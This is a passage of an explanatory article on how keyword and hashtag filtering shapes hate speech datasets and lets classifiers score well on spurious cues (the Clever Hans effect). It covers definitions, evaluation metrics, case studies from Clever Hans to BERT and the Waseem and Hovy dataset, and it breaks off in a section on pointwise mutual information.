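# Keyword and hashtag filtering in hate speech datasets, and the Clever Hans effect in classifiers

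## What a hate speech classifier learns from, and the Clever Hans effect

Hate speech detection is the automatic sorting of online posts into those that attack people because of a group they belong to and those that do not. Platforms use it to pick out posts for removal or human review, and social scientists use it to estimate how much abuse circulates and who receives it. The program that does the sorting, called a classifier, takes a text and returns a label, usually with a score. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) point out in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* that nearly all such systems depend on a training dataset, a collection of posts that people have already labelled. Large language models can now label posts from a written definition with no training examples, but researchers still need labelled posts to test them.

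Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample yields few of them. Researchers therefore often use a keyword filter, which selects posts for labelling only if they contain a word from a chosen list. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) counted 73 datasets out of 135 that relied on keywords or hashtags. A classifier trained on such a dataset can learn patterns created by the search instead of learning to recognise hate, and still score well on test posts collected by the same search. The Clever Hans effect, named after a horse, is the mistake of treating that score as evidence of real ability.

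### Hate speech, offensive language and abuse

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Most datasets use similar definitions that differ in details. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares the definitions of four datasets. One lists religion among the characteristics that count. Another covers innate characteristics, "actual or perceived", which clearly includes a man attacked for an ethnicity he does not have but fits abuse of religious converts less well, since their religion is not innate. The annotation instructions for HateXplain, a third dataset, are unpublished, so the paper uses Davidson's wording instead.

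Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions and broke them into 14 building blocks. Four of these appear in almost every definition: some form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic that the target shares with a group. Their definition of offensive language has the same elements except the link to the group, so hate speech is one kind of offensive language. For example, "You're an idiot" is offensive, and adding "like everyone from your country" makes it hate speech.

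Davidson and colleagues distinguished hate speech from offensive language because people quote rap lyrics and teenagers use slurs while playing video games. All 24,802 tweets in their dataset contained a term from a hate speech lexicon, but the labellers judged only 5% to be hate speech and 76% to be merely offensive. The labellers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive.

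Abusive language is the widest of the three terms. Vidgen and Derczynski use it to cover harassment, trolling, bullying and profanity as well as hate speech. The boundaries between the terms matter when comparing datasets, because the same message can be labelled differently in each. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of their 135 datasets had no reported definition, 71 used a borrowed one and 41 used a new one. When a classifier trained on one dataset does badly on another, some of its apparent errors may be correct under the first dataset's definition.

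Abuse also varies in how openly people express it. A central distinction in the typology of *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is between explicit abuse, which uses abusive words, and implicit abuse, which instead works through stereotype, sarcasm or coded phrasing. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives a mild example of each: "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit, and "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" is implicit. Most definitions would not count the explicit example as hate speech, because it mentions no group. The implicit example is closer to hate speech because it rests on a stereotype about the reader's background.

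Implicit abuse can be very hard to spot without context. Waseem and colleagues cite a remark that "most of them" are good at mowing lawns, which is recognizable as abuse only if the reader knows which ethnic group "them" refers to. They also cite forum users who wrote "Google" and "Skype" in place of slurs. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that models now do fairly well on explicit hate and much worse on implicit hate. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues built in 2017 erred in both directions. It missed a tweet that contained no slur but said that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had the right to live in the United States. It also misclassified a gay man's tweet welcoming an openly queer actor in the lead role of a major film.

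### How a classifier trains, and what a held-out test can show

To build a dataset, researchers collect posts and have people label them. Davidson and colleagues had at least three crowd workers read each tweet and kept the majority label. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal weights so that its output matches the labels more often. In 2017 the input was mostly counts of words and short word sequences. More recent work often starts with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on the labelled posts, which is called fine-tuning. Neither approach gives the algorithm a definition of hate. Any feature of the posts that helps predict the labels will reduce the classifier's errors, whether or not it has anything to do with hate.

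Before training, researchers set aside part of the collection, often a tenth or a fifth, and later score the classifier on those held-out posts. This helps detect a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a fault in the collection itself, because a random split copies the fault into both parts.

If a team takes its hateful posts from a football forum with a racism problem and most of its harmless posts from a gardening forum, the word "offside" will correlate with the hateful label equally reliably in the training and held-out posts. A classifier that flags football talk will therefore get a high held-out score, but on another platform it will flag match reports and miss racist remarks about gardeners. The held-out score accurately measures only how well the classifier predicts labels on posts that the same team gathered in the same way.

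### Reading the scores

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 held-out posts, of which people judged 50 hateful.

| | Classifier: hateful | Classifier: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hateful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| People: not hateful | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A classifier that never flags anything would be just as accurate.

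Precision for the hateful class is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 30 of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives about 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

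The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of about 0.97. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the per-class F1 scores, here 0.76, so it counts the rare class as heavily as the common one. An average weighted by class size would be 0.95 and would hide the low score on the rare class.

Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their best model, but its precision on the hate class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Even with perfect scores on the other two classes, the macro-averaged F1 could not have exceeded 0.84, so the 0.90 must be an average that weights the common classes more heavily.

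All these figures depend on a cut-off, the score above which the classifier flags a post. Average precision doesn't need one. The posts are ranked from highest score to lowest, and precision is calculated at each hateful post, counting that post and all those above it. Average precision is the mean of these values. If the only two hateful posts in a list are first and third, it is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or 0.83. The result approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the prevalence, the share of posts in the sample that are hateful, which is roughly 0.05 in the table's sample. An average precision of 0.40 is therefore about chance level on a sample that is 40% hateful, but well above chance on one that is 5% hateful.

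### The horse

Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten asked questions and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Hans could apparently add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and von Osten was in fact not cheating.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst took over the investigation and described it in his book *Clever Hans*. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests if nobody present did. For a card with an 8 on it, he tapped eight times when the questioner knew the number and fourteen times when nobody did. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but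 in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not.

Hans was responding to tiny, involuntary movements by the questioner. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped.

An earlier round of tests had used blinders that were too small. In 39 of those 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such cases as "could not see", which made it look as though Hans needed no visual help. This flawed control was worse than having none, because it seemed to settle the matter. Von Osten's exhibitions resembled a held-out test in which the questions could be new each time but the answers always leaked in the same way.

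### Photographs, arguments and silence

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the horse's name to image classifiers. They compared two classifiers that had learned to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, which summarise an image by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The researchers then traced each decision back through the classifier and divided its score among the pixels, producing a heat map of the areas that contributed to the decision. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. According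 to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, and those of horses very often had a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag sharply lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. The neural network did not rely on the tag, but it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the software added at the edges of the image. Neither model's test scores revealed these problems.

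The standard example in language processing is from the same year, in Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). They used a task in which the model sees a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Guessing gets 50%, and people without training average 80%. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run.

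Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had understood anything. They counted words and found that picking the option that contained "not" was possible in 64% of items and right in 61% of those. They then gave BERT only the two options, without the claim or the reason, which left no argument to follow. It still reached 71% at best. Finally, they added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong options. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

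They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Part of their evidence is weak. They explain the gap between 71% and 77% by adding the gains from showing the reason (four points) and the claim (two points), but those gains come from the best run. The median run did worse with the extra text than without it, so the sum may match the gap partly by luck. The collapse on the balanced items does not depend on that sum and is better evidence. But it leaves open what BERT might have learned from better examples than the 1,210 it was trained on.

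Benjamin Heinzerling made the comparison with the horse Clever Hans in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. A later search through reasoning datasets, *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021), found that the word "no" was a cue to the answer in two other well-known datasets, and that the balanced version of the argument task had the weakest cues of all. Cues in a prompt can similarly mislead larger models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) recounts that a line saying a famous professor favours option C makes a large language model more likely to choose C, whether or not C is right.

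The effect also recurs in medicine. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports 98.9% accuracy in detecting the disease from the silent parts of recordings alone. Accuracy fell to 63.1% after the researchers removed background noise and evened out the volume. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested five more clinical speech datasets and found that classifiers often did as well on silence as on the full recordings, or better, though they do not attribute all of the performance to such faults in the recordings.

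### Cue, spurious cue, shortcut, confounder

A cue is any feature of a post that helps predict its label in a given dataset. In the football collection, a racial slur and the word "offside" are both cues. "Offside" is a spurious cue because it predicts hate only as a result of where the team looked for posts. The slur would still predict hate elsewhere, though imperfectly.

A spurious cue is a property of the data, and a particular model may or may not use it. The source tag was available to both of Lapuschkin's image classifiers, but only one relied on it. When a trained model relies on a spurious cue, so that deleting "offside" from a post changes its classification, the cue is a shortcut for that model. The Clever Hans effect also requires someone to take the resulting score at face value.

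The confounder is whatever links the spurious cue to the label. Here it is the source, because the hateful examples came from the football forum, where posts contain football words. In other collections it may be a topic, or a few authors who wrote most of the hateful posts. Removing a cue from a dataset does not necessarily remove the confounder. Deleting "offside" from every post in the football collection would achieve little, because "goalkeeper", "penalty" and the club nicknames would still identify the forum.

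## What a keyword or hashtag filter does to a dataset

Researchers filter posts by keyword because hateful posts are rare in random samples. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label random tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, a team must label about 143,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones (1,000 ÷ 0.007). For part of *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) instead searched Nigerian tweets for 89 words associated with hate and 45 words for groups that often attract it. Of the 1,607 tweets they picked this way, 33% were hateful, so finding 1,000 hateful posts at that rate would take about 3,000 labels.

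The saving depends on the platform, the definition of hate and the word list. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) applied Twitter's own policy to a larger sample from the same day and found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful. In a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets, the share was 0.16%. Only 5% of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues found with their lexicon were hateful.

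| Sample | Hateful share | Posts to label for 1,000 hateful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random Nigerian tweets | 0.16% | 625,000 |
| Random tweets, Twitter's own policy | 0.29% | 345,000 |
| Random tweets, HateDay | 0.7% | 143,000 |
| Matches for a broad hate lexicon | 5% | 20,000 |
| Matches for the Nigerian word lists | 33% | 3,000 |

These counts assume one reader per post, but many projects use three. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three crowd workers read each of 9,667 tweets, or 52 cents a tweet. At that price, finding 1,000 hateful posts would cost about $74,000 if 0.7% of the posts were hateful and about $1,600 if 33% were.

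Keyword or hashtag filtering is the most common way to collect posts for hate speech datasets. In the survey of 135 datasets by Wang and colleagues, 73 used it, 26 collected posts sent to particular pages, forums or accounts where abuse seemed likely, 25 collected posts written by particular users, and 7 relied on scores from an existing model. These groups overlap because 47 datasets combined several methods. Vidgen and Derczynski found that 36.7% of the content in an average training dataset was abusive, and they estimated that the share on real platforms is probably below 1%. *ParsHate* (2026) reports that existing Persian datasets still rely on keywords or chosen profiles, and so contain too little implicit hate.

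### From a word list to labelled posts

To build a filtered dataset, a team usually compiles a list of query words, searches the platform for posts that contain any of them, takes a random sample if there are too many to label, and has people label the posts. Davidson and colleagues started with the lexicon of Hatebase, a website where internet users record hate terms. They searched Twitter for these terms, found matching tweets from 33,458 users, and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets in total. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained a lexicon term and had crowd workers label them.

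Rahman and colleagues point out that lawyers gathering evidence and doctors reviewing medical studies also start with a word search. They search very broadly, because missing a relevant document is a serious error. Hate speech researchers usually choose words that return a high share of hateful posts instead, because labelling each harmless match uses up part of the budget.

The list also determines what kinds of hate end up in the dataset, sometimes in ways its makers would not expect. *Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) started with 427 ethnic terms from Hatebase, 13 terms about gender and 7 about disability. Over five rounds, the researchers manually removed words with obvious innocent uses, such as "pancake", and then applied further filters to the matching tweets. Of the 28,318 tweets that remained, 13,272 contained gender terms, 8,059 disability terms and only 2,083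 ethnic terms. A few common insults accounted for far more tweets than hundreds of rare ones. Randomly discarding matches does not correct this imbalance, because it leaves the proportions the same.

A filtered dataset may contain none of the kinds of hate that the list-makers did not think of. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020), who organised a hate speech detection competition, warn in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* that hand-made lists may limit a collection to the topics and words that people remember. None of the eight Hatebase categories that ElSherief and colleagues used covers politics, yet political groups were the target of up to 66% of the hate in HateDay's random German tweets. Part of that gap exists because many definitions of hate speech leave out political groups.

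### The hateful posts that a search misses

Rahman and colleagues draw the effect of a word list as two overlapping circles, one for hateful posts and one for posts that match the list. The circles form three regions: hateful posts that contain a query word, harmless posts that contain one, and hateful posts that contain none. Most posts on the platform fall outside both circles, because they are harmless and contain no query word.

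Keyword filters collect harmless posts for several reasons. Some terms in the Hatebase lexicon, such as "charlie" and "bird", are ordinary words, and people also quote slurs in order to object to them. Topic words also match harmless posts, because people who attack a group and people who belong to it talk about the same things. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) compared Reddit forums that mocked fat people with forums for people trying to lose weight, and extracted the 15 most typical words from each set. Thirteen words were on both lists, including "weight", "diet" and "food". A search for such words would return a lot of friendly advice.

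A keyword search misses hateful posts that are implicit, misspelled or aimed at a group the list-makers overlooked. Saleem and colleagues found comments in a racist forum that called Black people "animals" or asked whether "they" were going to burn their own town again. Such comments can be hateful without containing a slur. Others parodied an accent with spellings such as "rayciss", which a search for "racist" will not find.

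A keyword filter can miss a very large share of hateful posts. In the random Nigerian sample, 94% of the hateful tweets (about 45 of 48) contained none of the query words that Tonneau and colleagues had used for their keyword sample. The exact figure is uncertain because the count is small, and a better list would have caught more. But the team had chosen the words carefully, drawing them from hate speech lexicons and online dictionaries and adapting them to the groups commonly targeted in Nigeria.

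Losing these posts harms training because the classifier never sees an example of such hate. It can recognise one later only through wording that the post happens to share with the matched posts. The loss also harms testing, because the held-out posts come from the same search. However badly the classifier does on hate without query words, its score will not fall. If c is the share of a platform's hateful posts that contain a query word, then

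recall on the platform = c × recall on matched hate + (1 − c) × recall on missed hate

and the held-out posts reveal only the recall on matched hate. Suppose c is 6%, as in the Nigerian sample, and the classifier finds 90% of the hateful held-out posts. Its recall on the platform could then be anything from about 5% to about 99%.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 7,000 are hateful, and a word list matches 1,400 of the hateful posts and 4,965 of the harmless ones. A simple detector flags every post that contains a word on the list. It finds 1,400 of the 7,000 hateful posts, a recall of 20%, and 1,400 of the 6,365 posts it flags are hateful, a precision of 22%. Both figures are too low for the detector to be useful.

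Now suppose a team builds a balanced dataset. In design A, it combines the 1,400 hateful matches with 1,400 harmless posts drawn at random from the platform. Only 0.5% of harmless posts contain a query word, so the team can expect about 7 among its 1,400. The same simple rule would then label about 2,793 of the 2,800 posts correctly, an accuracy of about 99.75%. Training on this dataset gives a classifier little pressure to learn anything else, and the classifier will still score very well on held-out posts from the same dataset.

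Design B avoids this by labelling all 6,365 matches and nothing else. Every post contains a query word, so the presence of one no longer reveals the label. But the particular word can still help predict it. Suppose the list has just two words and no post contains both. Word a occurs in 1,000 posts, 800 of them hateful, and word b in 5,365 posts, 600 of them hateful. A rule that flags only posts with word a correctly classifies 800 hateful posts and 4,765 harmless ones, an accuracy of 87%. Flagging nothing would be 78% accurate.

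| Rule | Accuracy, design A | Accuracy, design B | Precision on the platform | Recall on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any query word | 99.75% | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Flag word a only | 79% | 87% | 80% | 11% |

Design B gives the correct precision for the rule "flag word a", because the team labelled every post on the platform that contains the word. But it overstates the rule's recall, which is 57% within design B and only 11% on the platform, where the rule finds 800 of the 7,000 hateful posts.

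Even a trained classifier's precision on design B may not hold on the platform, because its predictions also depend on words that are not on the list. The platform has 988,035 harmless posts without a query word, and design B includes none of them. If the classifier flagged 1% of these as hateful, it would produce about 9,900 false alarms, more than the total number of hateful posts on the platform.

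Saleem and colleagues built a cruder version of design A as a baseline. They picked the 30 words most typical of a hateful Reddit community, then collected 50,000 random comments containing at least one of the words as positive examples and 50,000 containing none as negative examples. Nobody read the comments to check the labels, so a classifier that flags any comment containing one of the words is right every time on this dataset. The researchers tested classifiers trained on this data on a balanced mix of comments from the hateful community and random comments, where guessing gets 50%. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 70%, depending on the group under attack and how the researchers had chosen the words. Classifiers trained on the communities' own comments reached about 80%. The comparison favours these classifiers because the test, like their training data, counted every comment from a hateful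 community as hateful, but the keywords came from the same communities too.

### How selection changes what a classifier learns

Write x for the text of a post, y = 1 if the post is hateful, and S = 1 if it ended up in the dataset. A moderator needs P(y | x), the probability that a post with this text is hateful. It can lie between 0 and 1, because the same sentence may be an attack in one place and a joke between friends in another. Training on a filtered dataset estimates P(y | x, S=1), the same probability among the selected posts only. Bayes' rule connects the two:

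P(y=1 | x, S=1) = P(y=1 | x) × P(S=1 | x, y=1) ÷ P(S=1 | x)

A pure keyword filter depends only on the text, so posts with identical wording get the same result whatever their labels. The last two terms are therefore equal and cancel, leaving P(y | x). Random thinning doesn't change this, because it ignores the label. Design B therefore gives undistorted probabilities for the posts it contains.

Part of the harm comes from the posts the filter leaves out of the dataset. If a text has no query word, its probability of being selected, P(S=1 | x), is zero and the formula is undefined. The dataset contains no information about such texts, but the classifier will still score them, based on what it learned from posts that matched the filter.

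A second difficulty is that the formula applies to whole texts, while a classifier has to generalise from their parts. Hardly any two posts are identical, so the classifier learns how much each word or phrase contributes to the label, and these contributions may hold only in posts that contain a query word. Suppose that 20,000 posts on the invented platform contain the word "women" and 400 of them (2%) are hateful. Of the 6,365 matches, 500 contain "women", and 300 of those are hateful, because people often use the listed slurs against women. In the dataset, 60% of the posts with "women" are therefore hateful, against 22% overall. A classifier may then treat "women" as a sign of hate in any post, although only 100 of the 19,500 unmatched posts with the word are hateful. With enough data and a flexible model, it could learn that "women" matters only next to a slur. But training on this dataset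 doesn't penalise the simpler rule, because every post in it contains a query word.

Selection does more damage when it depends on the label. It is easiest to see this in odds, the ratio of hateful to harmless posts:

odds in the dataset = odds on the platform × P(S=1 | x, y=1) ÷ P(S=1 | x, y=0)

Design A keeps every hateful match but only one harmless post in 709. On the platform, 1,400 posts with a query word are hateful and 4,965 are harmless, so the odds that such a post is hateful are 0.28. The sampling multiplies these odds by 709, which gives 200, so a text with a query word is 99.5% likely to be hateful in the dataset, compared with 22% on the platform. For a text without a query word, the probability in the dataset is zero, because design A includes none of the platform's 5,600 hateful posts that lack one.

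If the team had sampled hateful posts at one fixed rate and harmless posts at another, regardless of wording, the damage would have been mild. The odds that a post is hateful would have changed by the same factor for every post, which leaves the ranking intact and requires only a different cut-off. Design A cannot be fixed this way, because multiplying zero by any factor cannot restore the original 5,600. However, sampling at fixed rates requires a random sample of hateful posts, which is the expense the filter was meant to avoid.

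Selecting posts by author also changes P(y | x). To collect examples of implicit hate, *Latent Hatred* (2021) started from organisations that the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, lists as hate groups. It took the three accounts with the most followers for each ideology and collected 4.7 million of their tweets from 2015 to 2017. It kept tweets containing one of the 25 nouns, adjectives and hashtags most typical of each ideology, then removed those with explicit slurs or swear words. A bland sentence about immigration is more likely to be hostile when one of these accounts posts it than when a random user does. A classifier trained only on the text will link this difference to the words. The risk grows when a few people wrote most of the hateful examples, as in Waseem and Hovy's widely used 2016 dataset, where one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets.

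Deletion can make selection depend on the label without anyone intending it. Many teams share only tweet IDs, and later users download whatever still exists. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that abusive posts disappear faster. On Twitter the effect may have been smaller than they feared. Tonneau and colleagues checked their tweets again five months after posting and found that 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. A platform that removed hate more thoroughly would distort a late collection more.

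### Hashtags

The effect of a hashtag filter depends on how people use the tag. Some tags name a topic or an event, such as an election or a television debate, and everyone joining the conversation uses them. Such a tag works like any other query word, and people still have to read the posts to label them. But the collected posts are full of the vocabulary of one event. If a team searches for a tag in the week after a riot, the name of the city may become a cue for hate, and a classifier that relies on it will flag tourists' posts about the city a year later. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a short collection window, especially around an event, can severely limit how well a classifier works on other posts.

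Other hashtags show the author's views, and researchers can use them in place of labels. A tweet tagged #whitepower is probably racist, so a team may label it without reading it. ElSherief and colleagues searched 18 months of Twitter's public 1% sample for 13 hashtags likely to accompany hate. Most were too rare to use. They kept 195 tweets with #whitepower, 70 with #nomuslimrefugees and 25 with a tag insulting Black people. Crowd workers later judged 95.6% of a sample from the wider collection of group-directed hate to be hate speech. That sample also included tweets from other sources, so the figure does not show how accurate the hashtags were alone.

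Even accurate hashtag labels cause problems if the tag stays in the text. Suppose the hateful half of a dataset consists of tweets with #whitepower and the harmless half consists of random tweets. The tag then identifies the class in both the training and held-out posts, so a classifier can score close to 100% without using any other word. This is called label leakage. It did not affect ElSherief and colleagues, who compared kinds of hate speech and did not train a classifier, but it would affect any classifier trained on their tweets with the tags left in.

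Deleting the hashtag used to collect the posts removes the most direct clue to their source. But people who use that hashtag often add related hashtags, slogans or links to the same websites, and these still reveal the source. Filtering by hashtag also selects people who are willing to declare their views, so a classifier trained on their posts may do worse on posts by people who hold the same views but deny it.

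Campaign tags are the least reliable, because supporters and critics both use them. ElSherief and colleagues also collected 597 tweets with #istandwithhatespeech, but left them out of most of their analysis after concluding that the tweets discussed hate speech and were not examples of it. If they had used the tag as a label, they would have mislabeled about two-thirds of the 887 tweets they collected by hashtag.

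Human labellers can separate supporters from critics, but they make mistakes too. In one tweet in the data of Davidson and colleagues, a user asked why nobody was boycotting an American football team whose name was a slur. The tweet included both the name and #ChangeTheName as hashtags. The labellers marked it as hate speech, and the researchers suspected that the labellers had skimmed it and reacted to the slur.

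### When a filter is a reasonable choice

Cost is the main argument for filtering, and for a small team it can be decisive. At the rate in the random Nigerian sample, a team that could afford 5,000 labels would expect to find 8 hateful posts, which is too few to train a classifier.

A filter can also reduce the amount of abuse annotators read, though this depends heavily on the list. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier work on hate speech datasets has largely ignored the health risks of reading such material for long periods. In the random Nigerian sample, 1.6% of tweets were offensive without being hateful, so annotators would read about 10,000 offensive tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. In the keyword sample they would read only about 500. With the broad Hatebase lexicon, where 76% of matches were offensive and 5% hateful, they would read about 15,000. Filtering also concentrates the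 abuse. Half of the Nigerian keyword sample was hateful or offensive, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 tweets in the random sample, which makes each hour of labelling much harder to bear.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who must use a lexicon choose a small, precise one over a large one that catches more. A small lexicon reduces annotation costs and annotators' exposure to abuse. It also leaves more of the platform's hate out of the dataset, which makes recall on the held-out test set even less informative.

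For some questions, the posts a filter leaves out do not matter. A linguist who studies how people use one slur needs only posts that contain it, so a random sample of those is the right sample. A hashtag filter can likewise suit a sociologist who studies the replies to one campaign, if the tag captures most of the conversation. Vidgen and Derczynski advise deciding what a dataset is for before building it, since the mix of posts that suits one purpose may not suit another.

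Using filtered posts to describe hate in general causes problems even if researchers never train a classifier on them. ElSherief and colleagues reported that religious hate dominates hate speech aimed at whole groups. In their data, 1,444 of the 2,543 such tweets concerned religion. However, at least 1,271 of those 1,444 came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and every tweet that ElSherief and colleagues took from it was about religion. The finding may reflect what Waseem and Hovy had collected more than what people on Twitter were writing.

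## How much of the accuracy on the Waseem and Hovy dataset came from sampling

The Waseem and Hovy dataset, about 16,900 tweets from 2016, is the best-documented case of classifiers learning patterns left by a keyword search. For several years researchers reported ever higher scores on it. Between 2018 and 2020 other teams examined the tweets and found that classifiers could score well by recognising a cooking show, talk about football and the output of three accounts. Experiments have given different results for how much of the accuracy came from those cues.

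### How the tweets came together

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which words recurred in hateful tweets and which users often posted such tweets. They then used Twitter's search interface to collect 136,052 tweets over two months, and labelled 16,914. Their 17 query words included an anti-Black slur, "feminazi", "immigrant", "islam terrorism", "notallmen", "gamergate" and "MKR", short for My Kitchen Rules, an Australian cooking contest whose viewers often wrote sexist tweets about the female contestants.

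Waseem and Hovy wanted harmless tweets that contained the same words as the hateful ones, such as a tweet arguing that banning Muslims solves nothing. They labelled tweets by eleven criteria, including using a slur, stereotyping a minority and defending sexism. An ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic also counted as hateful if its author had an offensive screen name. An outside annotator reviewed the labels. The dataset had 3,383 sexist tweets, 1,972 racist ones and 11,559 that were neither, so 32% were hateful. They left the classes unbalanced to keep the data realistic, but 32% is about 45 times the share that HateDay found in random tweets.

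Waseem and Hovy saw part of the problem themselves. They remarked on a "sampling effect", since many of the sexist tweets came from viewers of My Kitchen Rules. Among the character sequences that their classifier relied on most were pieces of "sexist" and "Islam", and also "kat", the name of a contestant. Its F1 was 73.9. (The papers on this dataset multiply F1 by 100, and so do the figures below.)

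The dataset quickly became popular, and the paper that introduced it had 189 citations by January 2019. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, call it one of the few freely available collections. It also had the advantage of separating sexism from racism. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the paper a Test-of-Time award in 2026, and the University of Edinburgh, in *Informatics research recognised with two ACL Test of Time Awards* (2026), credits it with helping to bring hate speech detection into language processing. Waseem now publishes as Zeerak Talat.

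### Six datasets, one classifier

By 2019 the scores on different abuse datasets were hard to compare, because each team used its own classifier and metric. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, therefore ran one classifier on six datasets, after merging each dataset's labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". They chose FastText, a simple program that averages learned vectors for the words of a text and classifies the average. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth had served as the test, and they measured macro-averaged F1.

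Three of the datasets came from boosted random sampling, which starts from a random sample and adds posts that are more likely to be abusive. The Kaggle dataset, for instance, takes comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and adds more by users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three came from focused sampling, in which researchers choose posts using query words, topics or pages that attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues also estimated how much of the abuse was explicit by counting the abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words.

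| Dataset | Platform | Sampling | Abusive posts | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1, same dataset | Average F1, other five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Mixed | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | Mixed | Focused | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
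| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | Focused | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | Facebook | Focused | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Abusive words are an easy cue, so classifiers should score lower on datasets with less explicit abuse. This holds for five of the datasets but not for the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain an abusive word, yet FastText scored 80.5 on it, almost nine points more than on the Warner dataset, where explicit abuse is more common. Either the classifier had learned to recognise implicit abuse only in this dataset, or it was predicting the labels from something other than the abuse.

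### Words that give the label away

To find out, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(word, abusive) = log₂ [P(word, abusive) ÷ (P(word) × P(abusive))] = log₂ [P(abusive | word) ÷ P(abusive)]

A value of 0 means the word carries no information about the label. Each additional bit doubles how often posts with the word are abusive.

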